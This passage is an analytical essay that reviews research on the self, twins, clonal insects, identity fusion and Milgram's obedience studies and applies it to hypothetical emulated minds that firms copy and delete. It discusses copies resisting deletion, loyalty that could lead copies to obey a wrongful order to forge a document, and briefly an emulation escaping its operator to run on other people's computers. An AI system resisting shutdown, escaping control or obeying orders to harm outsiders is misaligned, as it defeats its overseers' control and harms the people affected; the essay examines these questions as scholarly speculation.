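To test generosity, Nichols and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could keep the dose or give it to a stranger with the same illness, whose life it might extend by a shorter or a much longer time. Among the monastics, 72% said they would keep the dose even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years. In the other groups, between 26% and 34% said the same.

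| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52 | 3.0 | 3.6 | Not tested |
| Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| American Christians | 79 (all Americans) | 5.5 (all Americans) | 3.1 | 26% |
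| Nonreligious Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 5.5 (all Americans) | 3.3 | 31% |

The monastics' total scores on the full questionnaire, which also covers things like leaving one's family and punishment in the hereafter, were much like those of most other groups. They stood out in their fear of losing the self, which they are taught does not exist.

Nichols and colleagues suggest that memory is to blame. When a monk remembers something from his childhood, it seems to him that he was there, whatever he believes about the self, and when he imagines next year he imagines being there too. The doctrine can't remove this feeling, but it might remove the comforting idea that the same self goes on into the next life. A Christian or a Hindu who is dying can look forward to the survival of a soul. The monk may feel that he is about to lose the only self he has ever really believed in. (The monastics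 believed in life after death as much as other religious groups did, so a lack of belief in an afterlife can't explain their fear.)

This result is compatible with Buddhist tradition, which holds that argument can remove a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, but only long meditation can weaken the innate clinging to the self. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, and the researchers recommend testing people who are.

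This kind of comparison can't show that the teaching caused the fear. Monastics differ from American internet users in many other ways, and translated questions about "the loss and destruction of the self" may mean something special to people who regularly debate whether a self exists. Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Two-thirds of the Hindus selected the statement that no self stays the same, although they believed in an unchanging core self about as strongly as the Americans did. When answering the question about the medicine, the monastics may have thought that their own lives would do more good than a random stranger's. The researchers doubt that the fear score is a fluke, because they recruited from two separate monasteries and the two tests gave consistent results.

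### From denying the self to extending it

An emulation who sees her copies as herself expects to continue in the copy who goes home in the evening. Her belief is more like that of a Christian or a Hindu, who also expects to go on after the death of a particular body, than that of the monks, who deny that anyone continues. The study therefore can't refute the claim that identifying with copies would make deletion easier to accept.

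Leaving the monastics aside, the groups surveyed hold very different views about the self and the afterlife, yet their average fear of losing the self ranges only from 3.0 to 3.6, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Christians, whose religion promises them survival, scored about the same as nonreligious Americans. If a lifetime of expecting to survive death does so little to reduce that fear, an emulation's confidence that she will survive in her copies may not reduce it much either. She would have better evidence than any believer, because she could talk to the copy who will continue, but the copy would sound to her like someone else.

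The monastics are also a warning to an operator who might try to produce calm copies by training emulations in Parfit's arguments until they could recite them and sincerely agreed. The monastics have had that sort of education, and 95% of them say that it helps. An operator who relied on what the emulations said about their own feelings could be badly wrong about how they would behave at five to six. The copies might also no longer believe in a lasting self but still be attached to the one they have, which would make them poor members of a superorganism.

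The medicine question gives a rough baseline for willingness to sacrifice. The imaginary stranger was "very much like you", and the trade offered more than five years gained for six months lost. That ratio is over ten to one, compared with three to one in Shulman's example of B and C. Still, between a quarter and a third of the Hindus and Americans refused the trade. Most people would accept some such trade, and copies who share a whole past would surely be more generous than strangers. But a clan could hardly act as a superorganism if a quarter of its members refused to make way for the others, however much the others gained.

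### The few people whom surveys miss

These averages are weak evidence about the rare people on whom Hanson's argument depends, and surveys of this size could hardly detect them. If one person in ten thousand were truly calm about deletion, the fear-of-death study's sample of 1,585 would have only a 15% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 participants.

Even then, that participant would be hard to identify. In the medicine test, 73 of the 701 Americans gave contradictory answers, such as giving the stranger the dose when it would help less but keeping it when it would help a lot. At that rate, 10,000 respondents would include about 1,000 careless ones. If one in a hundred of those ticked the calmest answers by chance, there would be ten false cases for every real one. Surveys are more useful for predicting what happens if operators have to work with whoever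 volunteers.

Emulations would also have experiences that no survey respondent has had. For example, when the translator who splits into ten every morning has done so for 200 working days, the copy who continues remembers 200 splits and going home after each one. She has no memories from the 1,800 copies who didn't go home. The next morning, all ten copies will share her memories, and they may well be much less nervous about splitting than anyone answering a questionnaire today. But nine of them will soon learn that they are not going home, which their memories will not have prepared them for.

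## Natural clones: identical twins and clonal animals

Identical twins are the only human clones, and they have lived with something like a copy since birth. They grow from one fertilised egg, so they have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal twins grow from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in one home at the same time, so researchers can compare them to see how much it matters to have a clone rather than an ordinary sibling of the same age. An emulation's copies would be more alike than identical twins because they would also share memories.

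### Would an identical twin die for the other?

Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, questioned 898 twins from the Spanish region of Murcia, mostly in their fifties, in three samples. To measure identity fusion, they asked the twins to rate statements such as "I am one with my twin" from 0 to 10. Identical twins averaged 7.8 and fraternal twins 6.7, a gap of half a standard deviation. If we drew one twin of each kind at random, the identical twin would feel closer to their twin about 64 times in 100.

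Identical twins were also more forgiving. Among twins who had once felt let down because their twin hadn't defended them or had refused a favour, identical twins rated their willingness to trust their twin again at 9.6 and fraternal twins at 8.6. Identical and fraternal twins with no such complaint hardly differed.

Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, asked 1,443 twins from the same registry whether they would sacrifice their life to save their twin's. Identical twins rated their agreement at 7.9 and fraternal twins of the same sex at 7.4. This gap is small, and the gap between women and men was more than twice as large, with women more willing. Identical and fraternal twins did not differ detectably in their willingness to hit someone who threatened or insulted their twin.

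| Statement (rated 0–10) | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels at one with the twin | 7.8 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Would trust the twin again after a disappointment | 9.6 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Would do more for the twin than for parents | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Would do more for the twin than for children | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Would die for the twin | 7.9 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

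Being clones therefore seems to make twins somewhat more willing to die for each other, but fraternal twins already show most of that willingness. The questions were also hypothetical, and the twins risked nothing by telling an interviewer they would die for each other.

Some of the twins were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. On the question about dying, correctly labelled identical twins averaged 8.0 and correctly labelled fraternal twins averaged 7.5. The 152 identical twins whose families had raised them as fraternal averaged 7.9, and the 28 fraternal twins who believed they were identical averaged 7.7. These mislabelled groups are too small to settle much. But if believing that somebody is one's clone made people far more willing to die for them, the mislabelled twins' scores should have differed more from those of correctly labelled twins of the same type. Looking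 alike and getting on well may matter more than the belief.

Members of Shulman's superorganism have to put the group before everything else, but in the ratings even identical twins mostly rejected the idea of doing more for their twin than for their own children. An emulation's copies would at least start with the same family, since they all remember the same husband and daughter. That might unite them, or it might make them rivals if only one can go home to that family.

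Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged from 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Identical twins cooperated more often and were more likely to keep cooperating. An emulation's copies would have another reason to cooperate, which applies only faintly to twins. A minute after the split, two copies who face the same choice will very probably make the same one, so a copy who is about to betray the other can expect to be betrayed too. This reason weakens as the copies diverge, and it disappears when their situations differ, such as when only one is about to be deleted.

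### Does closeness make a loss easier to bear?

Identical twins seem to cope slightly worse than fraternal twins when their twin dies. We would expect the opposite if seeing another person as part of oneself made that person's death less of a loss. Segal and Bouchard (1993), in *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, surveyed 49 identical and 19 fraternal twins whose twin had died, and the identical twins reported significantly more grief. As a combined group, the twins rated their grief for their twin higher than their grief for mothers, fathers, grandparents and other relatives.

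Larger studies also find that identical twins grieve more than fraternal twins, but the difference is modest. *Psychobiological and evolutionary perspectives on coping and health characteristics following loss* (Segal and Blozis, 2002) used a scale from 1 (no grief) to 7 (total devastation). Among twins who looked back on the first two months after the death, identical twins averaged 5.9 and fraternal twins 5.5. Other twins rated their grief at the time of the survey, on average five or six years after the death, and here identical twins averaged 4.7 and fraternal twins 3.9. In both groups, twins who had been closer grieved more. *Comparative Study of Grief Intensity in Bereaved Monozygotic and Dizygotic Twins* (Graham, Munoz and colleagues) compared 467 identical and 227 fraternal twins and found a correlation of only 0.11 between the type of twin and the level of grief, so the type of twin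 accounts for about 1% of the variation. Only the death of a husband or wife caused as much grief as the death of a twin.

Among 423 survivors, Reed, Segal and Miller (2021) found that identical twins grieved more at both points in time, but their grief didn't fade significantly more slowly. An early study of 175 people had suggested that it did.

Many of these volunteers came from support groups for bereaved twins, whose members may have taken the death especially hard. Swedish health registers avoid that problem. *Risk of psychiatric disorders among the surviving twins after a co-twin loss* (Song, Larsson and colleagues, 2020) used them to compare 4,528 twins who had lost their twin with 22,640 who had not. Losing an identical twin raised the rate of first psychiatric diagnoses by 86%, and losing a fraternal twin by 33%. Most survivors never received a diagnosis, though. Those who had lost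 an identical twin had about 15 first diagnoses per 1,000 people per year, compared with 7 among identical twins whose twin was alive.

Closeness may not explain all of this. Song and colleagues warn that twins can share an inherited susceptibility to both mental illness and early death, and that identical twins share more of it. The gap between identical and fraternal twins was also much larger after accidents, suicides and other unnatural deaths, when losing an identical twin raised the rate more than fourfold and losing a fraternal twin raised it by 44%. After natural deaths, the increases were 46% for identical twins and 30% for fraternal twins. Another Swedish study, *Loss of a co-twin at birth and subsequent risk of psychiatric disorders*, found a 56% higher rate among 787 people whose twin had died within 60 days of birth, when they were too young to remember the twin.

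So closeness doesn't seem to make a twin's death easier to bear, and it probably makes it harder. This counts against the idea that a copy who feels at one with the others wouldn't mind the firm deleting them, and it fits the worry that an operator could use them as hostages. But a twin's death ends a whole life that nobody else remembers living. The continuing lawyer loses a copy who was identical to her that morning, whom she may never have met, and who had only ten hours of experience that she doesn't share. Copies who have worked side by side for years are more likely to grieve as twins do.

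The evidence also comes only from survivors. Hanson's claim is about whether the copy who ends finds this easier to accept because someone so like her will remain. Researchers could ask terminally ill twins whether they take comfort in knowing that their twin will live on, and whether identical twins take more comfort in this than fraternal ones. The traveller in Parfit's thought experiment got little comfort from this sort of thought.

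### Do copies try to be different?

In his 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that identical twins who live together differ from each other much more than twins who grew up apart. He concluded that an emulation in a family of a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in its values. If he is right, a clan of copies would find it harder to keep its members alike.

The twin data don't support Hanson's claim as he put it. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, more than 100 sets of twins or triplets who had been separated in infancy took a week of tests. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reported that identical twins raised in different homes were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as those raised in the same home. This result is surprising because it implies that a shared home does little to make twins alike.

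He may have had an older study in mind. In a conversation included in Quillette's *A Striking Similarity* (2018), the Danish twin researcher Niels Juel-Nielsen tells Thomas Bouchard, who led the Minnesota study, that James Shields found separated twins in Britain even more similar in personality than twins brought up together.

Samples of separated twins are small, so studies could miss a moderate effect. *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988) compared 217 identical pairs raised together with 44 raised apart. If twins raised together correlate at about 0.5 on some trait, the correlation for twins raised apart would have to differ by at least 0.2 to rule out chance. Many of the separated twins were also not very separate. Joseph (2015), a critic of this research, goes through the 19 pairs in a well-known 1937 study. The first pair,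 Alice and Olive, were adopted by different families at 18 months but had been living together for a year when the researchers examined them. If "separated" twins have often lived together, comparing them with other twins will tend to show little difference, whether or not sharing a home makes twins more alike.

Identical twins also don't seem especially keen to be different. Vázquez and colleagues asked twins in one of their samples how much they wanted to share experiences, including whether they preferred that both twins perform equally well on tests. Identical twins scored 7.5 out of 10 and fraternal twins 6.7.

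Members of a clan of a million copies might have reasons to differ that twins lack. When a million copies offer the same skill, each earns very little, so a copy who learns tax law could earn more than one who sticks to contracts. This competition supports Hanson's prediction better than the evidence from twins does. But it applies only to copies with time to retrain, and the most common copies may have only an hour. And although it gives copies a reason to learn different trades, that needn't affect how they see one another or whether they would forge a document.

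### When sacrifice can evolve

Identical twins have the same genes, yet they are barely more willing than fraternal twins to die for each other. In some insects, clones die for one another as a matter of routine. The usual explanation starts from Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 and Tornero and colleagues give as

C < rB

C is the number of offspring the helping animal loses by helping, B is the number of extra offspring the helped animal has as a result, and r is how closely the two are related. When rB is greater than C, genes that lead animals to help in this way tend to spread, because enough copies of those genes survive in the relatives.

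Suppose a young insect would have 10 offspring if it lived, but dying in a fight with a predator would let a relative have 15 extra offspring. Clones have a relatedness (r) of 1, so all 15 count. Since 15 is more than 10, a tendency to fight to the death can spread. Ordinary siblings have an r of 0.5, so the 15 count as only 7.5 and the tendency dies out. A sibling would need to have more than 20 extra offspring to make up for the death.

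The rule also applies to identical twins. As Segal and Blozis point out, an identical twin is as closely related to the other's children as to her own. Under the rule, a fraternal twin's life must be worth twice as many offspring as an identical twin's to justify dying for it. The ratings for dying, 7.4 and 7.9, differ by much less than that. But the rule describes which tendencies spread over many generations, and it doesn't directly describe what any animal feels. Identical twins are rare, at about one birth in 250, and seem to occur at random, so Segal and Blozis don't propose that humans have a special mechanism for responding to a clone. They think identical twins grieve more because people generally feel closer to relatives who resemble them.

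### Aphids and wasps that die for their clone

Many aphids reproduce without sex for much of the year, so a mother's descendants are all her clones. Some species live inside galls, hollow swellings they cause on plants, and produce soldiers. These are young aphids that attack predators such as hoverfly larvae with their mouthparts or horns, and many die doing it. In some species the soldiers never become adults. When something makes a hole in the gall of the Japanese aphid *Nipponaphis monzeni*, soldiers squeeze out their body fluids to plug it. Some get buried in the plug, and others get shut outside.

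The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays an egg inside a moth's egg, and the wasp egg divides into a thousand or more embryos inside the growing caterpillar. Most become ordinary larvae, which eat the caterpillar and turn into adult wasps. The rest become soldiers, which kill competitors inside the caterpillar, never reproduce, and die when their siblings have finished eating. Suppose 50 of 1,200 embryos become soldiers. If their deaths let at least 50 more of the others survive, no fewer copies of their genes are passed on. The soldiers look very much like the lawyer's ten copies, who end at six o'clock while another copy continues.

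The soldiers do attack some of their own family. The mother often lays a male and a female egg in one host, and the female soldiers then kill many of their brothers. Giron and colleagues (2004) found that soldiers attacked other larvae less the more closely related they were. Members of a clan of emulations could likewise be completely loyal to each other but have no loyalty to other clans, since Hamilton's rule doesn't predict that clones will be kind to outsiders.

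### Clones that cheat

Some aphids move into galls that belong to another clone. In a North American species, *Pemphigus obesinymphae*, Abbot, Withgott and Moran (2001) found that these intruders mostly stopped defending the gall and matured faster, so that they could reproduce sooner. Genetically identical aphids therefore behaved differently depending on whether the gall belonged to their own clone.

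Intruders also make sacrifice less worthwhile for the residents. In the example above, selection favors dying if r is more than 10/15, or two-thirds. If a soldier protects everyone in the gall and can't tell clone-mates from intruders, r is the share of the inhabitants that belong to its own clone. Selection therefore stops favoring the sacrifice once more than a third of the inhabitants are intruders.

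An emulation could be better than an aphid at spotting intruders, since she can ask questions that only a member of her clan could answer. But such questions would not expose a copy of her from last week whom the firm has since persuaded to report on the others, because that copy would know all the answers.

Clones can also live off the work of others, as some Cape honeybees of South Africa do. Worker bees can't mate, and in most kinds of honeybee the few that lay eggs produce only males. Cape workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, which are nearly clones of the mother. Around 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies, and descendants of a single Cape worker have been invading that subspecies' colonies ever since. They lay eggs, let the hosts raise their young and do very little foraging. The host colony loses its queen and dwindles,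 and the invaders move on to another.

Having nearly the same genes doesn't make the invaders a hard-working colony. They prosper because there are always more hosts. An emulation that escaped its operator could spread in a similar way if it found ways to run on other people's computers. Its lineage would need only one founder, just as Hanson's army of calm workers needs only a few, and the lineage and the army would compete. An operator that had selected its copies for calm would still have to watch for the one in a million that reacted differently.

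A clone's success can also undermine the reasons for sacrifice. In Hamilton's rule, r measures how much more alike two animals are than the average pair of competitors. While a clan of lawyers competes with other clans, a copy who gives way to another helps spread the clan's shared traits. Once the clan has driven everyone else out of the profession, all the remaining competitors have those traits. Competition can then favour only traits that still vary within the clan, including any attitudes that branches have picked up since they split, such as a reluctance to give way to the others.

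### Policing

Ordinary worker bees and wasps were long the standard example of voluntary sacrifice, since most raise their mother's young and have none of their own. In *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) argued that other workers largely force this sacrifice on them. Workers in many species can lay eggs that become males, but their nestmates often eat these eggs, a behavior biologists call policing.

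A comparison of nine wasp species and the honeybee found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species with more effective policing. In colonies with a queen, workers showed more restraint in species where they were less closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone explained their restraint. A honeybee queen mates with ten or more males, so most workers are only half-sisters. A worker is related to the queen's sons by 0.25 but to a half-sister's sons by only 0.125, so natural selection favors policing, which is very strict in honeybees. Kinship did matter in colonies that had lost their queen and where policing had broken down. There, workers showed more restraint in species where they were more closely related.

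Ten species is a small sample, and policing tends to be strongest where kinship is weak, so their effects are hard to separate. The result for colonies without a queen helps because it shows what workers do when nobody eats their eggs. For emulations, this suggests that if ten copies quietly stopped work at six every evening, an observer shouldn't assume they were content. They might have learned that resisting doesn't work. Such copies would be closer to Hanson's clan, which relies on contracts and enforcement, than to Shulman's. An observer would learn more about them by watching what they did when enforcement failed.

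Worker bees police one another without orders from a boss, because they are more closely related to some eggs than to others. A clan of emulations that owed fines to its operator would instead police its members for whatever the operator penalised.

### Instincts from a world without copies

Soldier aphids evolved their readiness to die because their ancestors lived among clones for a very long time. When soldiers died, their clone-mates reproduced and passed on the same genes, including those that had made some of them soldiers. Nearly every human ancestor, by contrast, was the only person with their particular genes, and when they died nobody carried on with their memories. A brain scan would copy the instincts that this history produced, including the fear of death.

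Making more copies wouldn't change this. Natural selection needs inherited differences, and copies made from one saved state start with none. A billion copies of the calmest person ever scanned would still be unusually calm humans. Somebody would have to alter or train them to make them more like soldier aphids.

Aphids show that a group of clones can thrive even when some members routinely die for the rest. But their example can't show that an emulated human mind would fit into such a group, because humans, unlike aphids, would have to reconcile their deaths with their plans for the future.

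Copies, unlike aphids, would have a shared past, which could make them loyal to one another. According to *Fusing concept to theory*, research on how people come to feel at one with others has concentrated on seeing signs of shared biology and going through life-changing experiences together. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports that painful experiences in particular have this effect, in groups including twins, military veterans and martial arts practitioners. The lawyer's copies would look the same and remember the same divorce and funeral.

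But unlike veterans, who remember having other people beside them, the lawyer's copies remember going through the divorce alone. They go through nothing together until after the split. Ten copies who spend a bad day on the same contracts, all knowing they won't continue past six, might become devoted to one another but feel much less for the continuing copy, who spent the day with clients.

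## Experiments on group loyalty, sacrifice and dissent

After a bad day, the lawyer's ten copies might feel united as a group. Psychologists can't copy people, but for nearly twenty years they have asked people how closely they are tied to a country, a battalion or a university, and what they would do for it. Most of this research is about fighting and dying for a group. A smaller part, which is more relevant to whether a copy would backdate a document, looks at what loyal people do when somebody tells them to do wrong or when they discover their own group doing it.

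### How to measure oneness with a group

*Comprehensive Identity Fusion Theory* (2024) traces the idea of identity fusion to conversations in 2005 between the psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez. Swann was trying to understand the attacks on the Twin Towers, and Gómez the Madrid train bombings. Psychologists had mostly assumed that people who act for a group temporarily set aside their personal selves and see themselves as interchangeable members. Swann and Gómez came to think that the people who take the most extreme action for a group keep a strong sense of their personal selves and draw on it when they act for the group.

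The simplest measure is a row of five drawings, each with one circle for the self and one for the group. In the first drawing the circles don't touch, and in the last the self's circle is completely inside the group's. Anyone who picks the last drawing counts as fused. In early studies about 40% of Spaniards picked it for their country, compared with 20% of Americans. In a later questionnaire, people mark how much they agree with seven statements like those the Spanish twins rated.

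Psychologists also measure ordinary group identification, which differs from an emulation's identification with her copies, using milder statements such as "Successes of my country are my successes". The two measures overlap a good deal. *Readiness to deny group's wrongdoing and willingness to fight for its members* (Besta, Gómez and Vázquez, 2014) found a correlation of 0.68 between them among 365 Polish participants.

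If fused people keep their personal selves, a reminder of the personal self should make them more willing to go to extremes for the group, just as a reminder of the group would. *Identity Fusion* (Swann, Gómez and colleagues, 2009) made this prediction, and *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) reports that experiments supported it. Reminders of the personal self had no significant effect on people who weren't fused. So even when a fused copy is acutely aware of her own experiences and friendships, rather than of being one of a group, she could still be ready to give them up for the other copies.

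### What people say they would do

In 2010 Swann, Gómez and others published four experiments based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Spanish participants answered online, and in each version they could choose to jump to their own death.

| Choice | Fused with Spain | Not fused |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to save five Spaniards (62 participants) | 75% | 24% |
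| Jump to save five Europeans, rather than let them die or divert the trolley onto one Spaniard (207) | 63% | 24% |
| Jump to save five Europeans, rather than save five Americans or do nothing (66) | 88% | 10% |
| Push aside a Spaniard who is about to jump, and jump instead, to kill five terrorists (171) | 63% | 4% |

How strongly participants identified with Spain in the ordinary sense made no difference to any of these choices.

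The last result is the strangest, because the terrorists would die whichever Spaniard jumped. Pushing the other one aside only changed which of them died. This could be a nuisance for an employer. If ten fused copies learn that one of them must be deleted early, they might argue over who gets to go, and the most persuasive copy may win.

In the third experiment, nobody chose to die for the Americans. Fused participants felt about as warmly towards Americans as the others did, so dislike doesn't explain this. The pensioners, whom the client is cheating, are outsiders to the clan in much the same way. But the participants had to choose between saving the Americans and saving five Europeans who were about to die on the next track. Fused Spaniards might well have jumped for the Americans if nobody else had been in danger.

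*Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez and colleagues, 2014) reports seven follow-up experiments. It begins by observing that most people think it virtuous to sacrifice oneself for others, but few say they would do it. Fused participants were the exception, and their emotional commitment to the group helped to explain why. However, participants answered on a web form, where it is easy to claim to be brave.

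### What fighters did

The Libyan uprising of 2011 let psychologists study people who had actually risked their lives. In *Brothers in arms*, Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues (2014) surveyed 179 revolutionaries, all civilians before the war. Nearly all felt fused with other fighters, so the researchers also asked which group they felt closest to. According to The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity*, 45% of those who fought on the front line chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those who didn't fight.

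Danger may have bound the front-line fighters together, or the men who were quickest to bond with a battalion may have been the ones who went to the front. The survey can't separate these explanations. If danger creates the bond, any group of emulated copies could become devoted to one another after facing enough danger together. But if some people bond more easily than others, an operator who wanted devoted copies would have to scan someone who bonds easily.

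Only about 1% of the revolutionaries felt fused with ordinary Libyans who supported the revolution but had not joined a battalion. The ten copies' devotion to one another might likewise not extend to the continuing copy.

Gómez and others (2017) interviewed fighters in Iraq, including members of ISIS, and combined the interviews with online studies. The most committed were ready to abandon their families for values they held sacred. *When the target matters* (Feigin, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the ISIS members, being fused with a value mattered more than being fused with a group. These fighters had also risked death in practice. Still, researchers can interview only survivors, and fighters who joined for money or under threat have reasons to claim nobler motives.

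Varmann and colleagues pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation with extreme support for a group, such as willingness to fight or die for it, was 0.50 for fusion and 0.37 for ordinary identification. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that about 67% of the more fused half of people would also be in the more willing half. With a correlation of 0.37, about 62% of the more identified half would be, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

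This result is strong by the standards of the field, but it is weaker evidence for a special state of fusion than the trolley experiments suggest. Fusion predicted extreme loyalty clearly better than identification did in published studies, but no better in unpublished ones. Among studies that measured both, Varmann and colleagues found that fusion was the better predictor and that publication made no significant difference. The circle drawings used in the trolley experiments predicted extreme loyalty less well than four of the five identification scales. Most of the data came from Spain and the United States, and most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether fusion came before the loyalty.

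Nearly all of this evidence also comes from what people say they would do. The Spaniards whom Feigin and colleagues surveyed averaged only 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 6 for willingness to fight and die for Spain. A correlation of 0.50 between fusion and willingness can occur even if hardly anyone is willing, as long as fused people score slightly higher than the rest.

### A group, a leader or a value

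Shulman's soldier would die for her country if other copies took up her commitments. She might be loyal to the copies or to the commitments, and a copy who works for a firm might also be loyal to the operator. *The Role of Identity Fusion in Violent Extremism* (Obaidi and Kunst, 2025) describes fusion as a commitment to a group, a leader or a set of convictions. Until recently, nobody had compared willingness to fight across all three.

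Feigin and colleagues ran three online surveys in Spain. The first asked 290 people about Spain, the second asked 258 people about a living leader they thought important, and the third asked 279 people about their religion or, if they had none, a value such as respect or solidarity. All three used the same questions about whether people felt at one with that country, leader, religion or value, whether they would fight and die for it, and whether violence would be acceptable in its defence.

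| Fused with | Correlation with willingness to fight and die | Correlation with support for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| A leader | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| A religion or value | 0.46 | 0.08 (not significant) |

People who felt at one with a value were more willing to make sacrifices for it, but not noticeably more in favour of violence. The researchers then randomly assigned 834 Jewish Israelis to answer questions about Israel, an Israeli politician or a value they associated with Israeli society, and found the same pattern. They finished the study before the war that began in October 2023.

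The participants chose agreeable values, so the third row is only weak evidence that an emulation with a cause would give up her life for it but wouldn't hurt anyone. The most violent movements also have values, and the ISIS members in Iraq were fused with theirs. The items about violence also worked somewhat differently for countries, leaders and values, so small differences between the rows may mean little.

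Fusion with a leader is the closest thing in this research to loyalty to an operator. Varmann and colleagues describe studies of American Republicans in which those who felt fused with Donald Trump were the most willing to violently persecute minorities and political opponents if he called for it. The request was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a copy devoted to the head of the firm may obey a bad order, perhaps willingly.

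Loyalty to a group and loyalty to a value can also reinforce each other. Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014) summarise a survey in a Moroccan community with links to militant jihad. Respondents were more willing than unwilling to make costly sacrifices only if they both felt fused with a family-like group and held Islamic law sacred. A clan of copies would combine the two more easily than most groups, because every copy of someone with a sacred value starts out holding it too.

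### Why people obeyed Milgram's experimenter

Stanley Milgram began the best-known experiments on wrongful orders at Yale University in 1961. Volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give a man in the next room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the most famous version, 26 of the 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram thought they obeyed because people in the presence of authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible.

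The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think this is wrong. In their account, which they call "engaged followership", the volunteers had to choose between the appeals of the experimenter and those of the man crying out next door. Those who carried on identified with the experimenter and believed that the research was worthwhile, rather than blindly following orders.

Their first argument comes from Milgram's many versions of the experiment. Of the volunteers who had to hold the man's hand down on a metal plate, 30% went to the end, as did about a fifth of those who received the experimenter's orders by telephone. Haslam and Reicher, with Joanne Smith, asked other people to judge how far each version would lead a volunteer to identify with the experimenter or with the victim. Obedience was higher in the versions where the judges expected volunteers to identify more with the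 experimenter.

Their second argument is about the wording of the four scripted replies that the experimenter used, in order, when a volunteer hesitated. The second reply was that the experiment required the volunteer to continue, and the fourth was that the volunteer had no other choice. Only the fourth is plainly an order. When the psychologist Jerry Burger partly repeated the study, everyone who heard the fourth reply refused to continue. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney later asked people online to choose insulting words for groups that became more and more likeable. People carried on longest when the researchers appealed to the needs of science, and direct orders worked worst.

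If they are right, shouting orders at the fourth copy may not make her obey. The firm would do better to explain how much the client's business matters, how many jobs depend on it and how highly the partners value her help. Hanson expects most copies to identify with their job and team, and those who do would be the most open to this approach. Their calm about deletion wouldn't help them resist it, because the firm wouldn't be threatening them.

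There are good reasons to doubt this, however. Haslam and Reicher's judges were guessing, half a century later, how Milgram's volunteers would have felt, and nobody measured their actual feelings. The versions also differed in other ways. An experimenter on the telephone can't see the dial, and some volunteers took advantage of this by giving weaker shocks than they reported.

Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed 91 recordings of interviews held just after the sessions. Many volunteers who had gone to the end said they had assumed that the man wasn't really being harmed. They did not tend to cite a belief in science. Gina Perry and others, who analysed questionnaires from Milgram's archive, found that volunteers who believed the shocks were painful were more likely to refuse. People don't always know or admit why they did something, particularly with the experimenter still in the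 room. But if many volunteers obeyed because they trusted that no harm was being done, a firm could get its document by lying about the harm, largely regardless of whom the copy was loyal to.

The psychologist Dominic Packer found that Milgram's disobedient volunteers were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the man supposedly receiving the shocks first demanded to be let out. This withdrawal of consent had more effect than his cries of pain. The pensioners won't make such a demand at two o'clock because they don't know that the document exists. The fourth copy has read the file and would have to object on their behalf.

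### When loyal members object

Packer's normative conflict model concerns people who disagree with their own group. He argues that the least attached members have little reason to complain, because they can leave or keep quiet if they dislike what the group is doing. Strongly attached members usually go along with the group, but they have the most reason to speak up when they think one of its habits is harming it, because they care what happens to it and intend to stay.

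The model's prediction therefore depends on how attached a member is to the group and whether she sees a conflict between what it does and some standard that matters to her. Packer tested people's willingness to voice an unpopular opinion, mostly using students. Strongly attached students were more willing than weakly attached ones to disagree openly about problems that affected the whole group. Packer and Alison Chasteen also found that strongly attached students became more willing to disagree when they thought about how a norm hurt the group. Thinking about how it hurt individuals didn't have the same effect.

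Students who criticise their university's drinking habits, for example, risk some awkwardness, whereas a copy who defies her firm risks deletion. The model also explains dissent for the group's sake, but the fourth copy's problem is that the forgery would hurt someone else. Her loyalty would give her a reason to object only if she thought the forgery would ruin the clan. Otherwise, any objection would have to come from another standard, such as her conscience.

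The least attached copies might also behave differently from Packer's students, because the copies can't leave. A weakly attached club member can stop coming to meetings, but a copy with four hours to live on the firm's computer can only do the work, refuse it or do it badly.

### Denying wrongdoing and reporting it

People have to recognize a wrong before they can object to it. Besta and colleagues asked Polish participants whether they agreed with statements such as "My country would never do anything bad". Participants who were more fused with Poland tended to agree more (r = 0.39). Once the researchers controlled for fusion, ordinary identification no longer predicted denial. Among 109 people who belonged to a religion, fusion with their religious group correlated with denial of its wrongdoing at 0.73.

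Their explanation is that a fused person would have to revise her idea of who she is to admit the wrong, so it is easier for her to conclude that nothing bad happened. Someone loosely attached to the group can distance herself from it instead. However, the studies don't show that fusion causes denial, and they didn't test whether anybody would hide evidence. Most of the Poles also disagreed that their country was blameless, with an average of 1.4 out of 6.

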